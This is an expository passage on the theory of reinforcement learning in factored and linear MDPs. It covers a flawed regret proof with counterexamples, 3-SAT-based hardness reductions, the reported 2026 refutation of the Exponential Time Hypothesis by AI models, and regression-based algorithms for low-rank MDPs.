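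This bound contains J where UCRL-Factored's contains √(JK). The difference comes from estimating joint distributions, because one row of a marginal table may have up to J possible outcomes instead of K, and the L1 error grows with the square root of the number of outcomes. Deng and colleagues attribute an extra factor of √J to models that do not fully factor. With single-machine basis functions, each row still has only two outcomes, so the factor disappears from the more detailed version of their bound.

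Even with larger scopes, a learner could avoid the extra factor if it knew that the variables change independently. Schnitzer and colleagues prove that an expected value over a product of polytopes, such as intervals of probabilities, is largest at a combination of their corners. The number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of variables, but a basis function for two machines has only four, so the oracle could try them all and keep the smaller factor tables.

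### The step that fails

The regret proof starts like the one for UCRL-Factored, using optimism so that it only has to bound how much the learner overestimates the value of its own policy. This part is sound because, as in approximate linear programming, weights that satisfy the constraints for the true model cannot give values below the optimal ones.

The proof then breaks the overestimate into one-step errors, which requires the constraint to hold with equality at every state the learner visits. Deng and colleagues justify the equality by saying that the constraints are tight at the optimum of the linear program.

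In a flat MDP, a version of this is true because each state has its own unknown value, which the minimization can lower until it meets one of its constraints. *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* proves for this case that the minimization program gives the same value as the search for the best model and policy. In the factored program, a weight affects many states at once, so a constraint at one state can keep the value of another state high.

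A one-step example shows this. Suppose there are two states, all true rewards are zero, and the basis contains only a constant function, so both states are assigned the same value w. The true value function, w = 0, lies in the span. Suppose also that the learner has visited one state so often that its optimistic reward is 0.05, and has never visited the other, whose optimistic reward is 1. The constraints are w ≥ 0.05 and w ≥ 1, so the solution is w = 1. At the well-known state, the value exceeds the right-hand side of the constraint by 0.95, and visiting that state again does not reduce this gap.

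Every policy earns zero in this example, so the learner loses nothing. The example refutes the step in the proof, but the theorem could still hold for another reason.

### A three-state example with growing regret

With two steps per episode, the gap can change the policy. Suppose there are three states, home, X and Y. The agent earns 1/2 per step at home and nothing in X or Y. From home it can stay or leave for X, and once in X or Y it remains there. Every episode starts at home, so the agent never reaches Y. The basis contains a constant and an indicator for home. The optimal values are 1 at home and 0 elsewhere at the first step, and 1/2 at home and 0 elsewhere at the second, so they lie in the span of the basis at both steps.

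The learner keeps separate reward records for X and Y, but the basis forces their values to be equal. After many episodes, the numbers for the second step approach these:

| | home | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward and optimal value | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimistic reward | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Value from the program | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The learner never observes Y, so Y's optimistic reward stays at 1, which raises the value of X to 1. Leaving home looks worth 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, while staying looks worth about 1. The learner leaves in almost every episode and earns 0.5 instead of 1. It stays only early on, or when it has so few observations of staying that the optimistic model assigns zero probability to remaining at home. The number of such episodes grows only logarithmically, so the regret grows like T/4, faster than any bound of order √T.

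The theorem is therefore false as stated. The example meets all its conditions, for instance with W = 3, and the constraint for leaving home is tight, so the learner takes the action assumed in the proof. The missing amount is the gap at X, where the program's value is 1 and the right-hand side of the constraint is close to 0. UCRL-Factored would instead assign X its own low value, and the high value of Y would have no effect because no action leads to Y.

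The figures in the table are the lowest values that satisfy the constraints at both steps. The printed objective sums only the first-step values, so it also allows other solutions, including some in which staying and leaving look equally good. This separate flaw can occur even when the model is known exactly, because a state that no best action leads to may receive too high a value at a later step without raising any first-step value. Summing the values at all steps in the objective fixes this flaw, but the program then gives exactly the values in the table.

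The problems this method is meant for often have states that never occur. In the grid with one moving object, the object is never in two cells at once, so a table that covers two cells has rows that stay unknown forever. Giving Y its own basis function would fix the three-state example, but doing the same for every unobserved combination could make the basis as large as the state space.

There seems to be no published correction. The university record for the paper by Deng and colleagues lists a single citation, which suggests that few researchers have built on the result. The planning result still holds. If the model is known and the objective includes every step, the planner finds the optimal values in polynomial time whenever they lie in the span.

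### What would make the constraints tight

Deng and colleagues remark that they solve a convex program instead of running value iteration, and so do not need to worry about whether the right-hand side of the Bellman equation stays in the span of the basis. The gap at X is another form of this problem. If the optimistic right-hand side were always in the span, the program could match it exactly in every state, and the step in the proof would hold.

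Theorists call a related condition linear Bellman completeness. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) defines it for functions of the state and action. For any weighted sum of the features at the next step, the expected value of its maximum over next actions must be a weighted sum of the current features. This requires much more than a linear optimal value function, because it must hold for every choice of weights.

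The three-state example satisfies even this stronger condition with three features: one for staying at home, one for leaving, and one for being in X or Y. The optimistic program still fails, because the uncertainty about Y is not a weighted sum of the features. Mhammedi and colleagues identify this as the general obstacle to exploration by bonuses. The set of value functions must also be closed under the bonuses, and it isn't closed under the usual ones.

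A learner could instead consider only weights for which the Bellman equation itself holds, up to the error in the data. In the example, the learner would infer from its observations of X that X's value is near zero, and the basis would carry this over to Y. This approach, called global optimism, needs only polynomially many samples. But Golowich and Moitra (2024) point out in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* that it requires solving a non-convex optimization problem.

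Golowich and Moitra give the first polynomial-time algorithm under linear Bellman completeness for any constant number of actions. Their theorem covers the three-state example. According to Mhammedi and colleagues, the algorithm takes time exponential in the number of actions and requires a bound on the weights of the value functions. Their 2026 algorithm removes both restrictions for environments with deterministic transitions, where only the starting state and the rewards are random. It builds, step by step, a small set of policies whose features span those of all other policies, estimates the rewards from data collected with these policies, and then plans.

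| Method | Condition on the values | Other restrictions | Polynomial-time learning proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues (2022) | optimal values in the span at every step | local tables, small induced width, few actions | planner only |
| Golowich and Moitra (2024) | linear Bellman completeness | constant number of actions, bounded weights | yes |
| Mhammedi and colleagues (2026) | linear Bellman completeness | deterministic transitions | yes |

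### How much the linearity assumption demands

Deng and colleagues argue that their assumption covers environments that earlier work on linear models could not. Much of that work assumes linear transition probabilities, which also make the action value Q(s, a) linear. This value is the reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

Their Proposition 1 shows that the optimal values of states can be linear when the action values are not. The example has N = 2^m states and any fixed set of φ features of states and actions, where φ < N. One action gives a reward of 0 and leads to a fixed state. The other leads to a random state and gives a reward of −1 or −1/2, chosen by a separate coin flip for each state. With one step per episode, the optimal value is 0 in every state, so any basis can represent it with zero weights.

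The action values of the costly action equal the coin flips. Once a weighted sum of the φ features matches the flips in at most φ suitably chosen states, its values in all other states are determined, and each matches its flip with probability at most 1/2. The probability that some weighted sum matches every flip is therefore at most 2^(−(N−φ)). For 20 variables and 1,000 features, this is less than 2^(−1,000,000).

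This MDP has no short description, however, because its rewards consist of N independent coin flips. The separation disappears in a factored state MDP with small scopes, because the reward is a sum of local terms and the expected next value is a sum of terms that each depend on one table row. The optimal action values are therefore always linear in a larger, but still polynomial-size, set of features, with one indicator for each row of the local tables. This does not make the transition probabilities linear, so algorithms for linear transition models still do not apply.

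Linear action values would not be enough for a known polynomial-time algorithm either. In *Sample and Oracle Efficient Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Linearly-Realizable Value Functions*, Mhammedi makes the stronger assumption that the action values of every policy are linear. The learner still needs an oracle for a classification problem, which is known to be efficient only when the number of features is constant.

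The ring does not satisfy Deng and colleagues' assumption for any horizon of two steps or more, because the gain from the best repair depends on all the machines together. Without repairs, the values would be sums of local functions, but with ten rewards remaining, each function would cover ten neighbouring machines.

The assumption thus fits problems in which choosing the best action does not link distant variables. In the grid, it holds because a safe policy makes all values equal. Deng and colleagues do not analyse the case where the optimal values are only close to the span of the basis, which is usual when the basis is chosen by hand. They still require local structure because learning with linear value functions is intractable in general without it.

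## Linear value functions without a factored model: hardness results

The optimistic linear program of 2022 assumes that the optimal values are linear in known functions and that the environment has local structure. The first assumption alone, which requires no scopes, local tables or elimination orders, is often enough to keep the number of samples small. But Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) proved in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* that it is not enough for polynomial-time learning unless NP = RP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can solve with a limited chance of missing a "yes" and no chance of wrongly answering "yes". Most theorists believe that it is smaller than NP.

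Du and others proved in 2021 that if the optimal state values V* and the optimal action values Q* are both weighted sums of d known features, the number of samples needed is polynomial in d and the horizon, however many states and actions there are. If only V* or only Q* is linear, a polynomial number still suffices for a fixed number of actions, but the number needed can be exponential once there are more than d actions. The known algorithms for these settings take time exponential in d or in the horizon.

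### Why methods that need few samples can take so long

Many of these methods keep a version space, the set of candidate value functions or models that the data have not ruled out. A well-known example is OLIVE ("optimism-led iterative value-function elimination"), which Jiang and others introduced in 2017. In each round, OLIVE picks the surviving candidate that predicts the highest total reward from the start and follows that candidate's policy. If the average total reward matches the prediction, OLIVE stops. Otherwise it finds a step at which the candidate violates the Bellman equation on average, collects data there, and discards every candidate with a large average Bellman error on those data.

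The number of samples grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 20 weights of 100 possible values each, there are 10^40 candidates, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 92. But a computer that goes through the candidates one at a time has to check all 10^40.

Finding a surviving candidate can be hard even when equations describe the surviving set. Suppose each candidate has one weight w_i for each variable of a 3-SAT formula and, for each i, some state has two actions worth w_i and 1 − w_i. If the Bellman equation for a preceding state requires the better action to be worth 1, then w_i must be 0 or 1. Suppose another state has three actions worth w_1, w_2 and 1 − w_3, and the best must again be worth 1. The weights must then satisfy the clause "x_1 or x_2 or not x_3". With one such three-action state per clause, the surviving weights are exactly the satisfying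 assignments, so finding even one survivor solves the formula.

Dann and others proved in 2018 that choosing a candidate value function in OLIVE is NP-hard even in flat MDPs, which other methods solve easily. Sun and colleagues constructed factored MDPs in which a learner that fits models needs exponentially fewer episodes than one that accesses states only through candidate value functions. But fitting models does not remove the computational problem, since their general method also searches a version space.

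Such results concern particular algorithms. In the example above, a learner could try the individual actions and observe their values. Kane and colleagues instead showed that the learning problem itself is hard.

### Turning a formula into an MDP

Their proof starts from UNIQUE-3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula known to have at most one satisfying assignment has one. The restriction hardly makes the problem easier, because Valiant and Vazirani proved in 1985 that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm for UNIQUE-3-SAT would imply NP = RP.

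For a formula with v variables, the state of the MDP consists of an assignment w and the number l of steps taken so far. The agent starts with every variable false. At each step, it has three actions, each of which flips one variable in the first clause that w does not satisfy. If that clause is "x_1 or x_2 or x_5", for example, all three variables are false, and at least one of them is true in the satisfying assignment w*. Flipping such a variable brings the agent one step closer to w*.

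The episode ends when the agent reaches w* or has taken H steps. It then receives a reward of 1 with probability

g(l, w) = (1 − (l + dist(w, w*))/(H + v))^r,

and otherwise 0. Here dist counts the variables on which the two assignments differ, and r is a whole number chosen in the proof. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, all rewards are zero.

The optimal value of every state is g(l, w). Each step raises l by 1 and lowers the distance by at most 1, so l + dist never decreases. An agent that always makes a correct flip keeps this sum constant.

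This value is also linear in known features. Code "true" as 1 and "false" as −1. Then

dist(w, w*) = (v − Σ w_i w*_i)/2.

Raising such an expression to the power r gives a sum of products. For r = 2, a typical term is a known coefficient times (w_i w_j)(w*_i w*_j). Here w_i w_j is a feature, since it depends only on the state, and w*_i w*_j is its unknown weight, which is the same in all states. There are at most 2v^r features in total. Since transitions are deterministic, the value of an action equals the value of the state it leads to, so Q* is also linear.

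### How a learner would solve the formula

To decide whether the formula is satisfiable, one can run the assumed learner on this MDP and check whether its policy reaches a satisfying assignment. The formula determines the transitions and features, so they can be simulated efficiently. The rewards at step H depend on the unknown w*, so the simulation always sets them to zero.

The learner will almost certainly not notice, because rewards at step H are very rare in the real MDP too. Kane and colleagues set H = v^r, so the probability of a reward at that step is at most about v^(r − r²), and a learner that plays far fewer than v^(r² − r) episodes would most likely see only zeros there. But the optimal value at the start is at least 1/2 for large v, so any policy within 1/4 of the optimum must reach w*.

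The proof works for every polynomial running time because the number of features grows like v^r while the final rewards shrink roughly like v^(−r²). For a learner that runs in time d^q, Kane and colleagues choose r = 8q. With v = 200 variables and q = 1, there are about 5 × 10^18 features, and a final reward has a probability of at most about 10^(−129). If simulating each call took about d operations, solving the formula would take about 3 × 10^37 operations, whereas trying every assignment takes about 10^60. For 20 variables, however, trying every assignment would be much faster.

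A modified construction shows that the problem is hard even with deterministic transitions and only two actions at each step. The rewards must be random, however. If the last step gave a reward of exactly g(H, w), the learner could calculate the distance from w to w* and find w* by comparing several final assignments. For deterministic transitions and rewards, Wen and Van Roy had already given an algorithm that takes time of order dH.

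### Which assumption of the 2022 program fails

The construction satisfies the linearity assumption of Deng and colleagues, including its local form. At each step, V* is a weighted sum of products of at most r variables. But the construction's transitions do not have small scopes. Whether an action flips x_5 depends on which unsatisfied clause comes first, and this can depend on all the variables. The reward before step H also depends on all of them, because it requires w to equal w*.

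If each variable occurs in only a few clauses, letting the environment check one clause per step might restore small scopes, but it would generally violate the linearity assumption. The state would include a pointer to the current clause, and the assumption would also cover states in which the pointer has already passed an unsatisfied clause. These states never occur in an episode, and their values are generally not sums of local functions. Variable elimination would face another obstacle, because the variables in a hard formula interact too much for the induced width to be small.

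### From polynomial to exponential hardness

Beyond ruling out polynomial-time algorithms, the 2022 paper proves a quasi-polynomial lower bound, which excludes running times of order d^(log d/log log d). The bound assumes the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis (rETH), which states that, for some constant c > 0, no randomized algorithm solves 3-SAT with v variables in time 2^(cv). The proof also relies on a result from *The Complexity of Unique k-SAT* (Calabro, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2006): if UNIQUE-3-SAT had algorithms running in time 2^(εv) for every ε > 0, then so would k-SAT for every k ≥ 3.

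*Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) strengthened the bound. In the earlier construction, a learner with enough time could eventually use the rewards it saw at the last step to find w*. Making these rewards exponentially small would prevent this, but a plain exponential function of the distance is not a low-degree polynomial, so it would need too many features.

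The 2023 construction divides an episode into rounds of v steps, in which the agent can flip each variable at most once. The final expected reward is a product with one factor per round, and each factor falls as the agent makes more flips in that round. A flip lowers the reward slightly more in later rounds, so the best policy corrects all the variables still available in the current round and the rest in the next. Only these two rounds' factors involve w*. Each is a low-degree polynomial that approximates an exponential function, so the values are again linear in a manageable number of features.

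To keep the final reward small, the construction must force the agent to flip variables. At the start of each round, the environment presents unsatisfied clauses whose variables are all still available, and the agent has to flip one variable in each. The proof uses formulas in which each variable appears in at most b clauses. Each formula is either satisfiable or has at least a fraction ε of its clauses unsatisfied under every assignment. The game ends if the agent satisfies more than a fraction 1 − ε of the clauses, since the formula must then be satisfiable. Until then, the agent must make at least about εv/b flips in every round, and over all the rounds the expected reward becomes exponentially small in v.

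Under rETH, no randomized algorithm then finds a policy within 1/8 of the optimum in time

exp(min(d, H)^(1/4)),

up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. A second version of the construction gives exp(√H) when d is at least H^(log H). Kane and colleagues also give algorithms that take time exp(min(d, √H)), again up to logarithmic factors, so the dependence on the horizon in the second bound is nearly the best possible.

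### Linear values for more than the optimal policy

A stronger assumption is that every policy has linear action values. Polynomial-time methods then exist if the learner can request samples from any state-action pair. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, study an intermediate case in which every policy in a given set Π has linear action values. The learner must do nearly as well as the best policy in Π.

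The case is hard even when Π contains exponentially many policies. The construction is essentially the earlier planning example with a clock. The agent sets the n variables of a 3-SAT formula one at a time, then receives the fraction of satisfied clauses as its reward. Each policy in Π chooses the action at each step regardless of earlier choices, so it corresponds to one complete assignment.

The values of all these policies are linear in about n³ features, which record the clauses already satisfied and what is left of the others. Consider the formula

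(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃).

Setting x₁ to true satisfies the left-hand clause and reduces the other to "x₂ or not x₃". The value of this action is 1/2, plus another 1/2 if the policy goes on to satisfy the reduced clause. The features encode which reduced clause is left, and the weights encode whether the policy will satisfy it.

Håstad's theorem on approximate satisfiability then implies that finding a policy within 0.05 of the best in Π takes more than polynomial time unless P = NP. Assuming rETH, Karimi and Tan prove a lower bound on running time for softmax policies, which choose each action with a probability that depends on weighted sums of features. The bound is exponential in d^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

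With a suitable clock, this environment has small scopes. But its optimal value function is generally not linear in the given features, because the best way to set the remaining variables depends on the earlier choices, and the policies in Π do not depend on those choices. In the 2022 construction, V* is local and linear, but the transitions are not local. Deng and colleagues' planner requires local transitions, a local linear V* and small induced width.

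Karimi and Tan describe policies and values with two different sets of features, and they leave open whether the problem remains hard when the two sets are the same.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which makes the same statement as rETH for algorithms without randomness. Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For formulas with n variables and any fixed clause length, it is

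2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))),

multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. This is less than 2^(cn) for every c > 0 once n is large enough. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, whose core an internal Claude model found without human input. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. By late November there was also a simpler refutation, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

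Both companies' algorithms are deterministic. Deterministic algorithms are a special case of randomized ones, so rETH is also false. The theorems that assume rETH are still valid as conditional statements, but they no longer establish their conclusions.

| Result | Running time excluded | Assumption | Does the assumption survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kane and colleagues (2022), main theorem | polynomial in d | NP ≠ RP | yes |
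| Kane and colleagues (2022), stronger bound | d^(log d/log log d) | rETH | no |
| Kane and colleagues (2023), both bounds | exp(min(d, H)^(1/4)); exp(√H) for very large d | rETH | no |
| Karimi and Tan (2025), greedy policies | polynomial | P ≠ NP | yes |
| Karimi and Tan (2025), softmax policies | exp(d^(1/3)) | rETH | no |

Polynomial-time learning therefore remains out of reach under the standard assumptions, including in the softmax case, which Karimi and Tan also describe as NP-hard. The new algorithm takes far more than polynomial time, and Fortnow points out that it gives no new results for NP problems in general, such as the travelling salesman problem. The hardness results for planning in factored MDPs do not use ETH either.

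The exponential lower bounds may still be true even though the hypothesis used to prove them is false. Their reductions also remain correct. A learner fast enough to violate the quasi-polynomial bound would solve UNIQUE-3-SAT in time 2^(O(v/log v)), which is still faster than OpenAI's algorithm. The 2023 bounds already ignore logarithmic factors in the exponent, so a weaker hypothesis would be enough for them, such as that, for some constant C, 3-SAT with v variables and a proportional number of clauses takes time at least 2^(v/(log v)^C). OpenAI's algorithm refutes this only for C below 1/2.

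The refutation has no practical effect on solving such formulas. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

### Low-rank MDPs and learning by regression

Assumptions about the transitions can avoid these hardness results. In a low-rank MDP, the transition probabilities have the form

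P(s'|s, a) = Σ φ_j(s, a) μ_j(s'),

where the sum has d terms and the learner does not know the functions φ_j and μ_j in advance. The 3-SAT constructions are not low-rank for any small d. In their tree-shaped versions, every action leads to a next state of its own, so the rank grows with the number of states.

*Breaking the Computational Barrier* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for low-rank MDPs, Opt-AC ("optimistic actor-critic"), that needs only calls to a supervised-learning procedure. In each iteration, it fits a transition model to the data by maximum likelihood and adds a bonus to the rewards of poorly explored actions. Then, working backwards from the last step, it uses regression to estimate the value of every action under the policy already chosen for later steps, and selects the best action at each step. Finally, it runs the new policy, with two random actions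 in each episode, to collect more data.

Earlier algorithms for low-rank MDPs assume a planner, or even a planner that also searches a set of models. With A actions and H steps, the best known way to build an ordinary planner from regression requires the regression error to shrink like A^(−2H), which is about 4 × 10^(−27) for 21 actions and ten steps. Evaluating a fixed policy involves no maximum over actions, so the allowed error shrinks only like 1/H. Huang and colleagues stress that these figures describe the best known methods and do not prove that planning must be harder than policy evaluation.

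Opt-AC finds a policy within ε of the optimum after order

H⁵d³A² log|Θ| / ε²

episodes, up to further logarithmic factors, where Θ is a finite set of candidate models that contains the true one. The previous best bound was larger by a factor of d. The number of regressions is of order H² per iteration, but each call counts as a single step even if fitting the chosen class of models is itself difficult.

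The learner must also know the rewards, be able to simulate its fitted models, and have a reference distribution that covers the states an optimal policy would visit in those models. A constant C measures how well the distribution covers these states and determines how accurate the regressions must be, but it does not affect the number of real episodes. For the ring of 20 machines with a fixed starting state, a uniform reference distribution has C = 2^20, because the starting state has probability 1 in the MDP and 2^(−20) in the reference distribution. With H = 10 and ε = 1, each regression must come within about 10^(−20) of the smallest possible squared error.

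Factored MDPs are usually not low-rank, even when they are simple. For example, suppose a system has 20 independent machines, each up at the next step with probability 0.95 if it is up now and 0.05 if it is down. Each machine's transition matrix has rank 2, and the ranks multiply, so the joint matrix has rank 2^20. With d = 2^20, the factor d³ in Opt-AC's bound is about 10^18, although 40 transition probabilities describe the whole system.
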